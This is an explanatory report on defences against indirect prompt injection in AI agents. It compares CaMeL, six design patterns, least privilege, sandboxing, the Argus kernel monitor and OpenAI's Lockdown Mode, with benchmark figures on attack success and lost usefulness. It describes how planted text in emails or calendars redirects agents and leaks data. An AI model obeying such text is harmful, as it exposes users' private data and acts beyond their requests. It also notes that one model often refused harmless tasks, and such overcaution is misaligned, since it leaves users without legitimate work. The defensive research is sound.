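CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. A later test by Ma and colleagues largely supports that claim on security, but CaMeL greatly reduced usefulness. The figures below combine the test's three simulations and use the revised attacks.

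| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

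The first two columns of figures are for tasks without an attack. The attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL were all in the travel simulation.

These are mostly small models, and stronger ones seem to lose less performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average.

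The security test used a version of AgentDojo that divides each simulation's tools among several agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL all involved boundary laundering, and none succeeded once the agents passed data separately.

However, these agents used only CaMeL's fixed plan, with no rules about where data could go. The tests therefore don't measure the protection that such rules add or how often they would block legitimate messages.

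Most of the lost usefulness came from planning too early. An ordinary agent can read in an email that the caterer has moved the lunch to Friday, then check Friday's room bookings. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its planning model anticipated the change. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added it to the tool descriptions. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and defences that only change the prompt.

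### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not expect a general-purpose assistant built on current language models to be reliably safe. They propose building narrower agents and describe six patterns for doing so. One of these is code-then-execute, which CaMeL uses.

| Pattern | How it works | What the assistant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Answering from what it finds |
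| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Adding a step because of something it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Comparing the full documents |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only through placeholders | Planning that depends on what the text says |
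| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Improvising, unless the program anticipated the need |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a search | Using the message's details in the final answer |

The patterns protect different things. With plan-then-execute, text planted in a calendar can't make the assistant send an extra email, but it can change the wording of an email already in the plan. With map-reduce, an attacker can at most get a malicious document counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a real invoice.

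Context minimization defends against hostile users rather than hostile documents. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount, the software can use the customer's message to look up current offers, then delete the message before the model writes its reply.

A company can combine patterns. The office assistant could use map-reduce to find the caterer's invoices and a fixed plan to send them to the accounts department. This assistant would handle open-ended requests poorly, such as dealing with whatever the caterer has written about.

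### Least privilege and isolated execution

Other restrictions work with existing kinds of agent. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its current task. To check whether the caterer has confirmed, the assistant needs to read mail from one sender, but it doesn't need to send anything or open the salary file.

A stricter rule limits an agent, once it reads a text, to the privileges of whoever wrote that text. After reading the caterer's email, the assistant could do only what the caterer could, so it could write to the employee but not open the event plan. Under this rule, Cline's issue-sorting assistant could not have run commands for a stranger who wrote an issue title, and Meta's support assistant could not have changed an account for someone who hadn't proved they owned it.

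The rule also blocks the employee's own request, which needs both the caterer's email and the event plan. The developer would have to divide the work between separate contexts and control what passes between them. Wen and colleagues did something similar with separate workers, which can pass the main agent only values in a fixed format. When the workers' tool calls were also checked, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.78% of the time. When there was no attack, the agents completed 64.36% of tasks, about the same as unprotected agents (63.54%). Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the main agent can choose its next step after seeing these values. This probably helps explain why it completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, but a false value can also influence which action it takes.

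A developer can limit what an agent's code can reach, if it turns out to be harmful, by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment that contains only the files the code needs and has no network access. Unlike CaMeL, which controls the calls an agent makes, a sandbox limits what any call can affect.

The operating system can enforce limits too. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which watches the requests that an agent's programs make to Linux, such as opening a file or contacting a server. Argus compares these with what the user originally asked for, stops a program that does something unrelated, and tells the agent what it stopped so the agent can find another way to finish the task.

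Argus blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on which of four models ran the agent. Task usefulness stayed between 96.8% and 98.4%. Argus works with existing agents and doesn't depend on how an attacker words the planted text. But it has to judge whether an operation fits the user's request, and some attacks get past that judgement. It is also better suited to agents that run commands on a computer than to the office assistant, because when the assistant uses an outside mail service, the connection looks the same at the operating-system level whether the message is the headcount or the event plan.

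### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has built some of these ideas into Lockdown Mode, a setting that customers can switch on. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company released it to organizations in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intended it for a small group at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and said most users didn't need it.

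Lockdown Mode closes routes through which private data could leave. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request that an attacker's server could record. ChatGPT also can't show images in ordinary replies or download files for analysis. Lockdown Mode turns off agent mode and deep research, which produces long reports from many sources. The software enforces these limits, so planted text can't make the model bypass them.

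OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes the setting's limits. Planted text can still cause false answers. The setting doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

Connected apps are probably the largest gap for companies. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, and administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let a trusted app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result, so they need to know who can read every channel, document and calendar the app can change. Microsoft's own engineers had overlooked routes of this kind in Copilot, as the ReLeak attacks showed.

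### Are guarantees worth the lost usefulness?

Willison argues that a defence which stops 99% of attacks has failed, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Tests by Nasr and colleagues support him, since persistent attackers got past defences that had looked nearly perfect. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so better wording doesn't help an attacker add a step to it.

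The case for relying on trained models and several imperfect checks is that strict designs prevent much of the work people want from an assistant, while newer models already resist most attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. They warn that this may reflect weak attacks more than a strong model, and note that no model resisted every attack in the Gray Swan competition. Trained caution can also lead models to refuse harmless tasks. Fable 5 often did so in the same test, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

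There are also designs between these two positions. Ma and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, again with revised attacks, show how much they differ.

| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 45.6% | 10.5% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls to those the request calls for | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT, which combines a plan with a model that checks for conflicting instructions | 59.6% | 2.8% |
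| ROPE, which lets sensitive inputs through only if they trace back to the user | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.5% |

On this model, the filter preserves less usefulness and provides less security than Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, so making a system less useful doesn't always make it more secure. ROPE looks like the best compromise, but some of the people who ran the test also designed ROPE.

Results vary by type of task. On more open-ended tasks, such as shopping and managing code projects, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without protection, 43.3% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested versions of Progent and CaMeL adapted for agents that run commands. Neither clearly made attacks less successful, and Progent cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of four models. Training the model did help in those tests. The adapted version of CaMeL kept only a simple check on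 commands, so its result is weak evidence against the full design.

Whether a guarantee is worth its price also depends on how much harm an attack can do. In a simple model, a protection is worthwhile if:

q(r₀ − r₁)H > (u₀ − u₁)V

Here q is the share of tasks in which the assistant encounters planted text, r₀ and r₁ are the attack success rates without and with the protection, and H is the harm from one successful attack. The shares of tasks completed without and with the protection are u₀ and u₁, and the value of one completed task is V.

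Suppose the assistant encounters planted text in one task in 1,000 (an invented figure). With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevented a successful attack in 1.3% of cases with planted text, but caused 29.8% of tasks to fail. At those rates, CaMeL would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about 23,000 times as much harm as an ordinary task is worth. With GPT-4o-mini, which was much easier to fool, the ratio is about 770.

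If a routine task is worth a dollar, a successful attack on the Haiku assistant would have to cost the victim about $23,000 to justify CaMeL's loss of usefulness. Theft of a company's customer records could easily cost more than that, but a wrong headcount for lunch would not. The threshold also depends heavily on the attacker. If a more determined one succeeded against Haiku half the time, and CaMeL still held that rate to 0.5%, the threshold would fall to about $600. People who expect such attackers therefore have good reason to accept a larger loss of usefulness than those who trust the present success rates.

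A company can make a different choice for each task. The office assistant could use a fixed plan whenever it sends mail or pays an invoice, because those tasks are fairly predictable and mistakes are serious. For open-ended reading, it could run an ordinary agent with no access to private files and no way to send anything out. The difficult requests need private data, text from strangers and freedom to improvise all at once, such as dealing with everything in the employee's inbox while she is on holiday.
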